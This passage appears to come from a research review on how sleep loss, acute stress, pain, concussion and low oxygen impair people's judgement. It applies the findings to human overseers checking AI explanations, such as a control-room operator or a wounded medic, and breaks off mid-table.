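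Being woken at night doesn't make every kind of judgement worse. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that it did not strengthen anchoring bias, the tendency to let an estimate drift towards a number one has just seen. This is mildly reassuring about explanations that display a probability, although anchoring tests don't measure reliance on AI.

### Results that do not fit

The neat division between familiar and changed rules has plenty of exceptions. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility*, reviewed 17 studies of people's ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking. Eight found that sleep loss reduced it, six found no significant effect and two found an improvement. (The remaining study found a loss in adolescents with obesity and a gain in those of healthy weight.)

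Two of the studies with no effect had results close to the opposite of what Harrison and Horne's account predicts. French doctors did a card-sorting task after night shifts, in which the sorting rule changes without notice. They coped with the changes about as well as after a night at home, but their processing speed, working memory and perceptual reasoning got worse.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a whole night without sleep consistently reduces flexibility, while the effect of a shortened night is unclear. "Consistently" seems too strong, since their table includes students who showed no significant change after 24 hours awake. The evidence on a single short night is weaker. After one night with three hours in bed, participants in *Acute Sleep Restriction Has Differential Effects on Components of Attention* were worse at filtering out distractions and holding back responses, but no worse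 at switching tasks. AJMC (2024) reported on a meta-analysis of 44 studies of one short night, with 1,087 participants, and its headline described a limited association with cognitive performance. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review that mostly found harm, cites a few studies without significant effects, particularly on economic choices.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Researchers have measured flexibility with card sorting, letter pairs, and naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, tasks that make different demands. The hour of testing may also matter. *Time-of-Day Variations and Effects of Total Sleep Deprivation on Attention* cites evidence that switching between tasks depends more on the body clock than on sleepiness. If so, an experiment run at 2 p.m. could miss a problem that would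 be obvious at 4 a.m.

Some of the errors that look like clinging to an old rule could instead be inconsistency. A reanalysis in *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025) found that people short of sleep responded less to differences in value and chose more erratically. Even so, the case for a specific weakness is fairly good when a person has missed a whole night of sleep and has to withhold a response that was right until recently.

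### What this suggests about reading an explanation

None of these experiments tested how sleep-deprived people judge an AI's explanation, so what follows is inference. An engineer who approves an AI agent's requests to change a live database might have a sensible rule of allowing a deletion if the explanation lists a backup made that day. The rule works for the first forty requests overnight. The next explanation also lists a backup made that day, but describes it as covering a different set of customers.

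A sleepless engineer could probably still apply the rule and explain it to a colleague. But this case meets the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. To stop the deletion, the engineer has to notice the extra clause, see why it matters and withhold an approval that has been right forty times. Those are roughly the abilities that suffered in Whitney and colleagues' experiments and in the military exercise.

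If this is right, a tired overseer will make mistakes mostly on requests that break the usual pattern, which are much of the reason for having an overseer. An organisation that tested its night staff only on routine requests might find hardly any decline, so a fair test would have to include these exceptions.

An engineer can reread an explanation on the screen, whereas the Washington State participants in the 2015 experiment had less than a second for each decision. The extra time should help, particularly with lapses of attention. But the officers had 15 minutes and a written briefing, and those woken at 3 a.m. still had trouble separating what mattered from what didn't. Rereading also depends on suspecting that there is something to find.

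The 2015 and 2017 experiments together suggest that an explanation should state outright when a case is unusual. Almost all the participants who had to discover the change from their results failed, while those who were told about it mostly coped. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differed and the first group had been awake twice as long. Harrison and Horne's more hopeful finding, that people who lose sleep keep up their performance on rule-based tasks, is also hard to apply to approving requests. People keep up their performance because the tasks interest them, and they may not be interested in the forty-first deletion request of the night.

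### Why people misjudge their own fatigue

Tired people usually know that they are tired, but they are bad at judging how much their performance has declined. In the two-week experiment, participants on short nights rated themselves sleepier at first, but after that their ratings rose only slightly while their performance kept falling. The ratings did not clearly differ between those who had six hours in bed and those who had four. Many seem to have got used to feeling sleepy and mistaken this for adapting to the lack of sleep.

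The evidence on a single night without sleep is mixed. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) assigned 182 people to either a night awake or normal sleep, gave them five short tests on a phone the next day, and asked how well they had done. As a group, the sleepless participants correctly judged that they had done worse. Only 51% of their ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group.

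Individual participants were poor at judging how their performance compared with other people's. Sundelin and colleagues checked whether people who scored above the median also rated themselves above it, and whether low scorers rated themselves below. The sleepless participants got this right 55% of the time and the rested ones 59%, when chance would give about 50%. Since even rested participants did little better than chance, the data don't show that a night awake destroys self-knowledge. The measure also compares people with one another, whereas someone deciding whether to start a shift needs to know how far they have fallen below their own normal level, which this experiment did not test.

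Other findings suggest that repeated short nights harm self-awareness more than one long period awake. Sundelin and colleagues describe research that tested both with the same error-monitoring task. People noticed fewer of their own mistakes after three nights of restricted sleep, but not after one night of total sleep loss. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, participants correctly reported that they were trying harder and doing worse. People can also underestimate their performance. Nurses on a night shift thought their reaction times were worse than the results showed.

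People may make these errors because they judge how well they did by how hard it felt. Effort and sleepiness are reasonable clues to performance, but the feelings and the performance can change independently. The sleepless drivers in the alcohol comparison judged their impairment fairly well until they drank coffee, after which they felt less impaired while their driving continued to get worse. A weaker error signal in the brain may also contribute. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a review of brain-wave studies, found that the electrical response that normally follows a person's mistake is often weaker after sleep loss.

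Overseeing an AI system may add to false confidence, though nobody seems to have tested this. An overseer who handles forty routine requests without difficulty may take that as evidence that they are fine, even though those requests didn't require the abilities that sleep loss is most likely to have impaired. Asking overseers to declare themselves fit for duty, as US airline pilots must, would probably catch more of those who were up all night than of those who have slept six hours a night for two weeks and now think of that as normal.

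## How acute stress changes judgement

Sleep loss takes hours or days to build up, but acute stress can start within seconds and be over before the shift ends. Suppose an AI tool in the control room of a chemical plant proposes closing a valve and explains why. The operator overseeing it would normally compare the explanation with the gauges before deciding, but an alarm has just gone off and the operator's heart is pounding. Researchers have mostly tested acutely stressed people on memory tests, puzzles and gambles, not on an AI's explanations, so anything we conclude about the operator is an inference.

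### Stress, hurry, workload and stakes

When an alarm sounds at a plant, the operator is frightened, has less time, has more displays to watch and has more to lose from a mistake. An experiment that changed all four together could show that people decide badly in emergencies, but not why. The reason matters for design. Being able to hold the plant in a safe state for ten minutes would protect even a frightened operator if lack of time causes most of the harm, but it might not help much if fear is harmful by itself.

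Psychologists often define stress by whether people think they can cope with a situation. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* cites one such definition, under which people are stressed when they judge that a situation exceeds their resources and endangers their wellbeing. High stakes alone therefore don't make someone stressed. For example, a surgeon may operate calmly when a life depends on it. People can also be stressed when little is at stake, as when a student is terrified of a speech that has no consequences.

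Some laboratory methods combine stress with time pressure and workload. *Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task* describes one, the Montreal Imaging Stress Task, in which people do sums on a screen and believe that observers are judging them. The program makes them fail often by shortening the time allowed or making the sums harder, and it displays messages such as "Too slow". Poor performance could therefore be due to stress, time pressure or workload.

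### The fast response and the slow one

*Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025) describes two bodily responses to a threat. The faster one is a rush of adrenaline, which raises heart rate and sweating within seconds. Both return to normal within minutes of the threat ending. The slower one releases the hormone cortisol, which frees stored energy and pauses digestion. Cortisol starts to rise within minutes and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after the threat ends.

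Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, put 21 pilots through a stressful interview, during which their average heart rate rose from 79 beats a minute to 98. It dropped to 85 during the half hour of memory tests that followed, and the pilots' anxiety scores fell most of the way back to their resting level. But their cortisol at the end was still about 55% higher than at rest. The plant operator might feel calm half an hour after the alarm and still not be back to normal.

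### A job interview with no job

The Trier Social Stress Test is the standard way to cause acute stress in a laboratory, and *Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026) describes the procedure. Participants have five minutes to prepare a speech about why they should get their dream job. The researchers then take away their notes and send them into another room to give the speech to two "experts" in lab coats, who film them and never smile, nod or answer a question. After speaking for five minutes, participants spend another five counting down aloud from 2,047 in steps of 17, starting again whenever they make a mistake. In the control version, they talk about their hobbies with nobody watching and count upwards in steps of 15.

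This method separates stress from the other factors fairly well, because everyone afterwards takes the same test under the same time limit, with no job at stake. The separation isn't perfect. Shields and Yonelinas (2018), in *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, point out that the subtraction itself taxes working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. They add that another common method, holding an arm in ice water, requires people to keep resisting the urge to pull it out.

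A bigger limitation is that researchers who use the mock interview usually measure working memory only after it ends. Their results therefore apply mostly to the hour after a fright, when cortisol is high and heart rate has fallen.

### Memory, flexibility and restraint

Shields, Yonelinas and Matthew Sazma published the best-known meta-analysis of this research in 2016. It pooled 53 studies of how acute stress affects executive functions, the abilities people use to control their thinking. They found that stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules, which sleep loss can also reduce. Stress also affected inhibition, making people better at holding back a habitual response but worse at ignoring distractions.

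Most of the figures appear in two later replies to critics, one by Shields and Yonelinas and the other by Shields (2017), in *Response*. The measure is *g*, the difference between stressed and unstressed people, measured in standard deviations. A negative value means stressed people did worse.

| Ability | Typical test | Effect of stress (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive flexibility | Switch from one sorting rule to another | −0.34 |
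| Holding back a habitual response | Cancel a key press at the last moment | +0.30 |
| Sustained attention | Press a key for every digit except one | −0.29 |
| Other tests of ignoring distractions | Respond to a target among irrelevant items | −0.18 |

These effects are modest. A *g* of −0.34 would put the average stressed person about 37th from the bottom among 100 unstressed people, instead of 50th. (That figure leaves out one study whose method of causing stress was in dispute.)

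Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected to how the meta-analysis had sorted its tests. In one test, people press a key for every digit except one. This looks like a test of holding back a response, so Dang moved the four studies that used it into that group. The apparent benefit of stress then shrank to 0.06, with a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.29. Shields replied that earlier research justified the original sorting, but agreed that the effect of stress on inhibition was still an open question.

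The disputed test matters here because it resembles the job of an overseer who approves almost every request. All four studies that used it found somewhat worse performance under stress, though the difference was clear in only one. When Dang combined them with two studies of a similar test, the effect was −0.13 and could have been zero. There is therefore only weak evidence that stress makes people worse at withholding a routine approval, weaker than the evidence that sleep loss does.

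Dang also found that stress barely affected people's ability to repeat a list of digits (−0.06). Since stress seems to impair performance on tests in which people must rearrange or update what they remember, Dang suggests that it harms people's ability to manipulate information in working memory, but not their ability to store it. If so, the plant operator could read that the tank is at 80% and remember the number, but have trouble working out whether it fits with the flow rate on another screen.

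Newer work has made the effect on working memory less certain. *Psychosocial stress has weaker than expected effects on episodic memory*, a review of 51 studies, found that social stressors such as the mock interview lowered performance on executive function tasks but not on working memory tasks. Another meta-analysis found a slight improvement in working memory among older adults (0.16, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.33), which is relevant because many experienced overseers are much older than the students who take part in most of these studies.

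The studies may disagree because researchers tested people at different times. Geißler, Friehs and Domes reviewed the laboratory research and proposed that noradrenaline, a close relative of adrenaline, impairs working memory for the first 10 minutes after stress, and that cortisol impairs it again from about 25 minutes. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, then tested 56 people before a stressful or harmless task and again 4 and 24 minutes after it. They found no effect on working memory. This is evidence against the early decline, but the last test may have been slightly too early to detect the later one.

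In the 2016 meta-analysis, stress impaired working memory more the longer researchers waited between the start of the stress and the test. But this finding comes from comparing different studies, and Shields and Yonelinas want to see it repeated within a single experiment. For now there's no good basis for a rule such as "wait 15 minutes after an alarm before approving anything".

Stress can have opposite effects even on the same test. Shields and Yonelinas cite two studies in which people had to cancel a response at the last moment. Stress improved performance in one and impaired it in the other, and nothing in their meta-analysis could explain the difference.

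### Stress and running out of time

Tests of executive function isolate one ability at a time, but judging an explanation takes several together. Doroc and colleagues wanted a decision task that also combined several abilities and had a right answer. They recruited 42 people, mostly university students, for two sessions, usually several days apart. One session began with the mock interview and the other with the harmless version, and the order varied between participants. Participants then solved 72 packing problems in each session.

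Each problem showed the weights and values of eight items. Participants had up to 40 seconds to work out whether any selection of the items would fit within a weight limit and reach a target value, and then answered yes or no. Half the problems had a solution, so guessing would score 50%.

The researchers could also calculate how hard each problem was. A problem is hard if the target is close to the best value that anyone could achieve:

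IC = |p − p\*| / Σv

Here p is the target, p\* is the highest value that fits within the weight limit, Σv is the total value of all eight items, and a *smaller* IC means a harder problem. In one of their examples, the limit is 80 kg and the target is $158. The best selection weighs 75 kg and is worth $165, while all eight items are worth $224. The IC is 7/224, or 0.031, which makes the problem hard. With a target of $142, the IC would be 0.103 and the problem would be easy. The 27 people in the main analysis, whose cortisol had clearly risen, got 90% of easy problems right but only 69% of hard ones.

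The paper's title states that acute stress impairs decision-making, but in *Stressed and rushed?*, Doroc reports that stress alone had "little to no effect on decision quality". Both statements come from the same data, and they differ because the first describes an average over all the problems. A one-standard-deviation larger cortisol response was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point drop in accuracy. The drop was about the same for easy and hard problems, which surprised the researchers.

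They then noticed that participants had used the full 40 seconds on 36% of the problems, and analysed those separately.

| Problems | Accuracy in the stress session compared with the control session | Change in accuracy for each standard deviation of extra cortisol response |
|---|---|---|
| Participant used all 40 seconds | −5.7 points | −4.5 points |
| Participant answered sooner | −1.1 points (within chance) | −0.7 points (within chance) |

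Most of the harm came from problems on which people ran out of time. If the loss is 4.5 points on those problems, which made up 36% of the total, and 0.7 points on the rest, the average loss is about 2 points, close to the 1.7 behind the title. The title describes the average fairly, but the popular summary better describes where the harm occurred.

Neither version is fully reliable. "No effect" without time pressure is too strong, because the data are compatible with a loss of up to 4 points. The researchers also did not vary the time limit. Everyone had the same 40 seconds, and people with a larger cortisol response were slightly more likely to use them up. Running out of time could therefore be partly a result of stress, or a sign that the person found that problem especially difficult. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the time limit. Doroc says the combination of stress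 and time pressure was unplanned, and the team is now trying to replicate the result.

The kind of mistake people make under stress may matter more than the number of mistakes. When stressed participants ran out of time, they more often answered "no", meaning that the problem had no solution. On problems that did have a solution, their accuracy was 83% when they answered in time and 57% when they didn't. Doroc calls this pessimism, but the paper also mentions the simpler explanation that "no" is the natural answer for someone who has looked for a solution and not found one.

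On the first reading, a stressed overseer would be more pessimistic and reject more requests. On the second, the overseer, who is looking for faults, would treat "I haven't found it" as "it isn't there" and approve more of them. The second seems more likely to cause trouble in the control room, where the operator might check two gauges, run out of time and let the valve close. No one has tested this, and it is separate from any effect of stress on trust in AI advice.

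### Choosing before seeing all the options

Psychologists often describe stress as narrowing attention, which can be useful. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets*, a study of military parachute jumping, describes evidence that stressed people give less attention to things that are irrelevant to the task. In the largest benefit that Dang lists (0.61), stressed participants were better at naming the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself. But those participants knew in advance what to ignore, whereas an overseer who opens an explanation doesn't yet know which line matters.

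In one experiment, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer that recorded the order in which they looked at the possible answers. Some were under stress they could control, some were under stress they couldn't control, and the rest were under no stress. Both stressed groups chose an answer before seeing every option more often than the unstressed group did, and they went through the options in a less orderly way. Whether they could control the stress made no difference. How people scanned the options was also related to whether they answered correctly.

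The stressed participants didn't look at everything, even though they had no time limit. This is the best reason to doubt that extra time alone would solve the problem. An operator with ten minutes to spare might still read only the recommendation and the first supporting reason, then press "approve" without reading the line about a faulty sensor.

The University of Basel's *Decision making under stress* (2015) reports a similar result from another research group, whose stressed participants limited their search for information. It suggests that this may sometimes be sensible. If the first two facts usually settle the matter, a person who stops there will save time and seldom be wrong. But the mistakes would occur on the unusual requests, as they probably do with tired overseers.

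Doroc and colleagues' eye-tracking data fit the idea of narrowing less well. Participants looked at only about a tenth of an item more per problem in the stress session than in the control session, and spent less time on each item before moving on. The difference in time did not hold up in a stricter analysis. Perhaps stress makes people search less thoroughly, and the task determines whether they look at too few things or too many, but this is a guess based on thin evidence.

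### When stress makes no difference, or helps

Stress might make an overseer reckless or overcautious, and either would shift their criterion for objecting. Rose (2023), in *Stress and risk*, looked for such a shift in 194 people, a much larger sample than in most such experiments. Participants went through a group version of the mock interview or a control task, then chose between the two coin-toss gambles in each pair, one safer than the other.

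Earlier studies had disagreed about whether stress makes people take more risks or fewer, and Rose suspected that careless mistakes were part of the reason. Someone who likes risk but sometimes clicks the wrong button will choose some safe gambles by accident and look more cautious than they are. The analysis therefore estimated mistakes and attitude to risk separately. It found no overall difference in attitude to risk, and a further statistical test favoured there being none. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, but could have missed a small one.

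Some people even choose better under stress. Byrne, Cornwall and Worthy (2019), in *Acute stress improves long-term reward maximization in decision-making under uncertainty*, ran two experiments with 50 people each. Participants had to learn from experience to give up small immediate rewards for larger ones later. In both experiments, those who had first endured cold water while someone watched and judged them learned this better than those given warm water.

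The finding may not hold more widely. *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* reports that stress reduced people's focus on long-term rewards, and that stressed people were worse at adjusting their bets to the odds. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pooled 11 studies of a simpler choice, between less money now and more money later, and found no consistent effect. There is no good reason, then, to assume that a stressed overseer will be rash or timid, so an organisation wouldn't know which of the two to correct for.

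### From a mock interview to a fire

The laboratory results could easily understate the harm, because a bad interview hurts a person's pride, whereas a fire can kill them and keeps burning while they decide. The results also come from unusually healthy people. To get clean hormone measurements, Doroc and colleagues accepted only 18- to 35-year-olds who took no medication, worked no night shifts and weren't going through a stressful period. Those rules would exclude many control-room operators.

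One field experiment suggests that more intense stress does more damage. Taverniers and colleagues tested Special Forces candidates in 2010 and found that high-intensity stress raised their cortisol and impaired their working memory and their memory for where things were. Dang's meta-analysis includes this experiment and four studies of milder stress that used the same test of repeating digits. The effect was −0.70 among the Special Forces candidates and ranged from −0.11 to +0.28 in the other four studies. The margin of error for the candidates runs from −1.47 to 0.06, so the true effect could be very large or zero.

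Laboratory studies could also overstate the harm. A packing problem is unrelated to the interview that came before it, whereas the plant operator's explanation is about what set off the alarm. Doroc and colleagues cite evidence that people under stress learn better when the material is related to the source of the stress. Most participants are also untrained, and a student who has never faced an interview panel may find it more frightening than a veteran operator finds a familiar alarm.

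Liang and colleagues tried to narrow that gap. Their 42 participants all held commercial pilot's licences, and the researchers adapted the interview to suit them. The 21 pilots in the stress group answered questions from aviation exams in front of a psychologist and a flight instructor, both in uniform, who frowned at some of the answers. Afterwards all the pilots watched a series of digits and judged whether each matched an earlier one.

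Stress made no overall difference to the pilots' performance, although the researchers had expected it to make them worse, especially when the task was hard. When pilots had to compare each digit with the one just before it, the stressed group did slightly better, with 95% correct against 92%. Their sensitivity score on this version was also higher (3.48 against 3.12), but chance could explain that gap. The groups did not clearly differ on the easier and harder versions. The pilots were young men with an average of just over 230 flight hours, and they did the task at a desk, so the results may not carry over to a cockpit emergency.

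Liang and colleagues also cite a real emergency, the 1996 mid-air collision over Charkhi Dadri in India. They blame stress, which they think made the pilots forget to stop descending at their assigned altitude. But without a control group, we can't tell whether a calmer crew would have avoided the crash.

How people see a demand may matter as much as how severe it is. A meta-analysis of 62 studies with 7,418 participants found that people who felt challenged, because they thought they could cope, performed slightly better than people who felt threatened, because they thought they couldn't. The same alarm might therefore impair a new operator and have little effect on a colleague who has rehearsed that failure many times.

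## How injury, pain and lack of oxygen change judgement

Rehearsal may keep an operator calm when an alarm sounds, but it does not reduce the effects of a head injury. Suppose an army medic oversees an AI tool that recommends which casualties a helicopter should take first, and explains why. A shell lands nearby and leaves the medic with a broken ankle, a mild concussion, a bleeding wound, ringing ears and a burned right hand. A colleague then injects the medic with morphine.

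The medic's injuries would each interfere with the explanation in a different way. Pain draws attention away from it. A concussed medic may forget the beginning before reaching the end. Heavy blood loss could leave the medic feeling fine while their judgement fails. Ringing ears might make a spoken explanation inaudible, and with a burned hand the medic might see that the recommendation is wrong but struggle to press the button that stops it. Researchers have mostly studied these problems one at a time, in people who weren't overseeing an AI system, so applying their results to the medic is an inference.

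### Pain

Acute pain seems to disturb simple attention. *Association of Pain During the Evaluation of Delirium* summarises a 2019 meta-analysis of eight studies, in which people in pain were less alert and made more errors after misleading cues about where to look.

Results on harder tasks are more reassuring. *The Disruptive Effects of Pain on Complex Cognitive Performance and Executive Control* (Keogh, Moore and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 62 adults, half of whom worked with a heated plate on one ankle. The plate's temperature kept moving between just above and just below their pain threshold. In one task, participants cooked five simulated foods with different cooking times, aiming to have them all ready together. They also had to set as many places as they could at a table on another screen. The researchers told them to prioritise the cooking.

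The analysis excluded ten people who did the task wrongly. Pain had no significant effect on the cooking, but people in pain set an average of 32.6 places, compared with 38.0 for the others. They seem to have kept up the cooking, which was the main task, at the expense of setting places.

An overseer in pain might do the same. If the medic sees the job as loading the helicopter, checking the explanation against the casualties is secondary and will probably suffer first. Pain might do less harm if training had made checking the medic's main task. This is speculative, because the experiment never swapped the two tasks' priorities.

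Keogh and colleagues also gave participants a word puzzle with an easy half and a hard half. People in pain found as many words as the others, but they remembered having divided their time less well and having switched between the halves more often. The researchers suggest that pain distorted people's view of how they had worked, since the two groups' actual behaviour did not differ significantly. That seems doubtful, and their memories may have been about right. On average, both groups remembered about three-quarters of the switches they had made, and the group in pain did switch more, though that difference could be due to chance.

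In *Impact of Experimentally Induced Pain on Logical Reasoning*, Gubler, Zubler and Troche (2024) gave 98 women a series of visual logic puzzles. During the second half, 51 of them had painful heat applied to both forearms and rated the pain at almost 5 out of 10 on average. They did no worse than the other 47, who felt only pleasant warmth, although recordings of their brain activity suggested that they had less attention to spare for the puzzles.

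Laboratory pain is probably easier to ignore than a broken ankle. The women knew the heat was harmless and could lift their arms off the plate at any time. Gubler and colleagues note that people with chronic pain do show losses in complex thinking, although these patients are also more often tired, anxious or depressed. A review of hospital care, *Shared Decision-Making in Acute Pain Services*, however, states that acute pain reduces the capacity to decide and tends to make people choose riskier options. It also warns that patients may play down their pain, so asking the medic how much the ankle hurts might not reveal much.

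### Concussion

*Cognitive Impairment Following Acute Mild Traumatic Brain Injury* (De Freitas Cardoso, Faleiro and colleagues, 2019) compared 28 healthy people with 53 patients tested at the bedside in a Brazilian trauma hospital within 24 hours of a mild head injury. More than nine in ten patients had full marks on the Glasgow Coma Scale, meaning they opened their eyes unprompted, knew where they were and moved when told to, so many would have looked fit to carry on.

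| Test | Concussed patients | Healthy people | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mental state, out of 30 | 23.8 | 27.2 | Yes |
| Drawings recalled after five minutes, out of 10 | 7.5 | 9.0 | Yes |
| The same drawings recognised among others, out of 10 | 9.9 | 10 | No |
| Digits repeated in order | 4.7 | 5.2 | No |

A concussed medic might therefore repeat a short recommendation perfectly but lose track of the reasons a few minutes later. Recognition was less impaired than recall, which suggests that keeping the evidence in view would help more than relying on the medic to remember it. But almost everyone scored 10 on recognition, so that test may have been too easy to reveal a loss.

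Patients who had passed out did not perform clearly worse than those who hadn't, so not having passed out is poor evidence that someone is fit for oversight.

The head injury may not explain the whole difference. Eleven of the patients had drunk alcohol in the previous 12 hours, and the comparison group were healthy volunteers, not people in hospital after a fall or an assault. De Freitas Cardoso and colleagues cite other research that partly addresses this by comparing concussed patients with people who had injured bones or joints. Three to five days after the injury, the concussed patients had worse recall, attention and working memory, and processed information more slowly. This comparison is better evidence that concussion itself slows thinking, though it doesn't cover the first hours after injury.

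### Low oxygen and blood loss

Hypoxia is a shortage of oxygen in the body's tissues. *Effects of Acute Hypoxic Exposure in Simulated Altitude in Healthy Adults* (Ramírez-delaCruz, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) pooled 37 studies in which 925 people breathed air with reduced oxygen, equivalent on average to an altitude of about 3,500 metres. Reactions slowed by 0.23 standard deviations and accuracy fell by 0.20, both small effects. Memory fell by 0.93, which would be a large effect, but the studies disagreed so much that the true figure could be between 0.17 and 1.68. Tests of attention showed no clear effect.

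Accuracy did not fall in some of the studies with the lowest oxygen levels. The researchers think people may have slowed down to avoid mistakes, which an overseer with a helicopter waiting might not be able to do.

The greater danger is that people may not notice their own impairment. *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation* (Shaw, Cabre and Gant, 2021) reports that hypoxia makes impairment harder to recognise in oneself and can bring euphoria and a strong sense of wellbeing. It cites a flight simulator study in which more than 20% of participants took no emergency action while hypoxic, and 17% took emergency action when they were not hypoxic.

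In *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure* (2026), Hanakova, Socha and colleagues had 23 healthy young adults, most of them active pilots, breathe through a mask for two 15-minute sessions. The first supplied normal air and the second supplied air like that at 6,200 metres. Participants didn't know which was which. Thirteen (56.5%) reported becoming hypoxic in the thin air, but so did five (21.7%) in the normal air. If we treat the first figure as hits and the second as false alarms, their sensitivity (d′) to their own condition was only about 0.9.

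This shows that people can miss a serious shortage of oxygen, but not that they missed a decline in their own thinking, because the researchers measured no significant decline. Participants named ink colours and rotated shapes about as well in thin air as in normal air. Practice may have hidden some of the harm, since they always did the tests in thin air second.

People who lack oxygen can also be slow to notice it. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* (2026) describes an experiment in which pilots reported no symptoms for about eight minutes. In *Hyperventilation and Hypoxia Hangover During Normobaric Hypoxia Training in Hawk Simulator*, young military pilots noticed their symptoms when their blood oxygen had dropped to 69% on average, from a normal level of about 97–99%. They then typically took 25 to 42 seconds to complete the emergency steps, but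 one took 340.

People may also shift their effort towards easier tasks as their oxygen runs low. In *Relative Severity of Human Performance Decrements Recorded in Rapid vs. Gradual Decompression*, Beer, Mojica and colleagues (2024) found this shift among participants in a multitasking test. An overseer who did this might keep approving simple requests at a good pace and neglect the one that needed thought.

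It is unclear how long the effects of low oxygen last. Shaw and colleagues describe an experiment in which blood oxygen recovered within about a minute, but reactions stayed slow throughout the ten minutes of further testing. Beer and colleagues found no lingering impairment.

Bleeding reduces the brain's oxygen supply differently from thin air, because the medic's lungs may work normally but there is less blood to carry the oxygen. A fingertip sensor could still give a reassuring reading, because it measures the share of the remaining haemoglobin that carries oxygen, not how much blood is left. Doctors recognise confusion as a sign of severe blood loss, so a bleeding overseer might also lose insight. We can't work out from the altitude experiments how much blood a person would have to lose before that happened.

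In *Mild Normobaric Hypoxia Exposure for Human-Autonomy System Testing*, Stephens, Kennedy and other NASA researchers looked for a safe way to impair pilots mildly, so that later studies could test systems that respond to a pilot's condition. Fifty-seven professional pilots did written or computer tests, a multitasking exercise and a simulated flight, spending ten minutes of each in air with as little oxygen as at 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres). Their performance did not drop significantly on any of these tasks, so the method was too weak for its purpose. The pilots reported that the simulated flight took more effort in the low-oxygen air, but this result needs caution because the printed test statistics don't match the stated significance levels. The experiment did not show how an impaired pilot deals with automated advice.

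### Damaged senses, damaged hands and painkillers

Some injuries leave judgement intact but make it hard to take in information or respond. A medic deafened by a blast could still reason well about an explanation on a screen, and one with bandaged eyes could do the same with a spoken explanation. Low oxygen can impair the senses and movement as well as thinking. According to Shaw and colleagues, people above 15,000 feet may see less at the edges of their vision, find colours dimmer and lose fine control of their hands.

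A hand injury mainly threatens causal power, one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, and a better explanation can't restore it.

Morphine can make people drowsy and slow, but it also relieves pain that would otherwise take up attention, so its net effect on the medic could be good or bad. The two laboratory pain experiments don't show which, because both excluded people who were taking painkillers. A medic who feels much better after the injection might also wrongly assume they are fit for duty.

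### Explaining a trial to someone having a heart attack

Some of the closest evidence on explaining a decision to an acutely ill person comes from drug trials. Staff enrolling heart attack patients have to explain the trial and ask for consent quickly, when the patient may be frightened, in pain or on morphine.

Williams, French and White (2003), in *Informed consent during the clinical emergency of acute myocardial infarction*, studied 399 patients at 16 hospitals in New Zealand and Australia who were eligible for the HERO-2 trial. Only 63 of 346 patients (18%) read the information sheet before they agreed or refused to take part. Reading it required the education of an 18-year-old school leaver, and only 22% of patients had gone beyond secondary school. Even so, 89% of those who consented said they had understood the information well or partly. But when the researchers graded 145 patients'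 competence to decide, they put 75 (52%) in the lowest grade and found 26 (18%) not competent to consent.

The process met the regulatory requirements for clinical trials. An organisation could similarly show that it gives its overseers a written explanation with every request, while having little idea whether they read it.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the heart attack, because the study had no healthy comparison group and many healthy people sign forms without reading them. A 2015 review, *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research*, also reports low reading rates in another heart attack trial, where 28% of 103 participants and 7% of 78 people who did not take part read the sheet.

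Most patients still want to be asked for their consent. *Emergency Consent* (2019) surveyed patients, and people who had decided on a patient's behalf, about clinical trials in stroke and heart attack.

| View | Stroke trials | Heart attack trials |
|---|---|---|
| Felt able to make the decision | 100% | 91% |
| Glad that someone had asked permission first | 92% | 83% |
| Would have preferred the doctor to decide and ask later | 16% | 26% |
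| Wished they had not had to sign a form at the time | 17% | 35% |

People who had felt less certain about their decision were less keen on being asked. *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction* describes a Swedish trial in which staff gave a short spoken explanation during the emergency and written information afterwards. Of the patients, 88% found the spoken explanation adequate, and most disliked the idea of being asked only after treatment.

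"Adequate" here is the patients' own judgement, which may partly reflect their trust in the staff. This is weak support for short AI explanations, since an overseer who trusts the AI may not check what it tells them. *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)* (Kashur, Ezekowitz and colleagues, 2023) compared spoken and written consent directly, but it had only 18 patients, too few to show which people understand better.

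The patients' wish to be asked also matters less for overseers. Patients have a claim to decide because the treatment happens to their own bodies. The medic may want to stay in charge too, but the casualties will suffer if that is a mistake.

### Whether the medic can still decide

Doctors assess capacity to distinguish patients who need help with a decision from those who can't make it. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out the usual four criteria in 1988. A patient must be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to their own situation, reason about the options and express a choice. Each assessment applies to one decision at one time, so a patient may be able to choose lunch but not weigh up surgery, and may be able to do both the next morning. Good practice is to try help such as plainer words or a hearing aid before concluding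 that someone lacks capacity.

These criteria were designed for patients and set a rather low bar for overseers. A patient with capacity may make a foolish choice about their own body, a freedom that an overseer does not have with other people's lives. An overseer could meet all four criteria and still miss more errors than the job allows.

Suppose the AI tool recommends that the helicopter take casualty A before casualty B because B's pulse is steady. The explanation also gives the time of B's last pulse reading, which was 20 minutes ago. A supervisor questions the wounded medic by radio.

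| Criterion | What the supervisor asks | How the medic responds |
|---|---|---|
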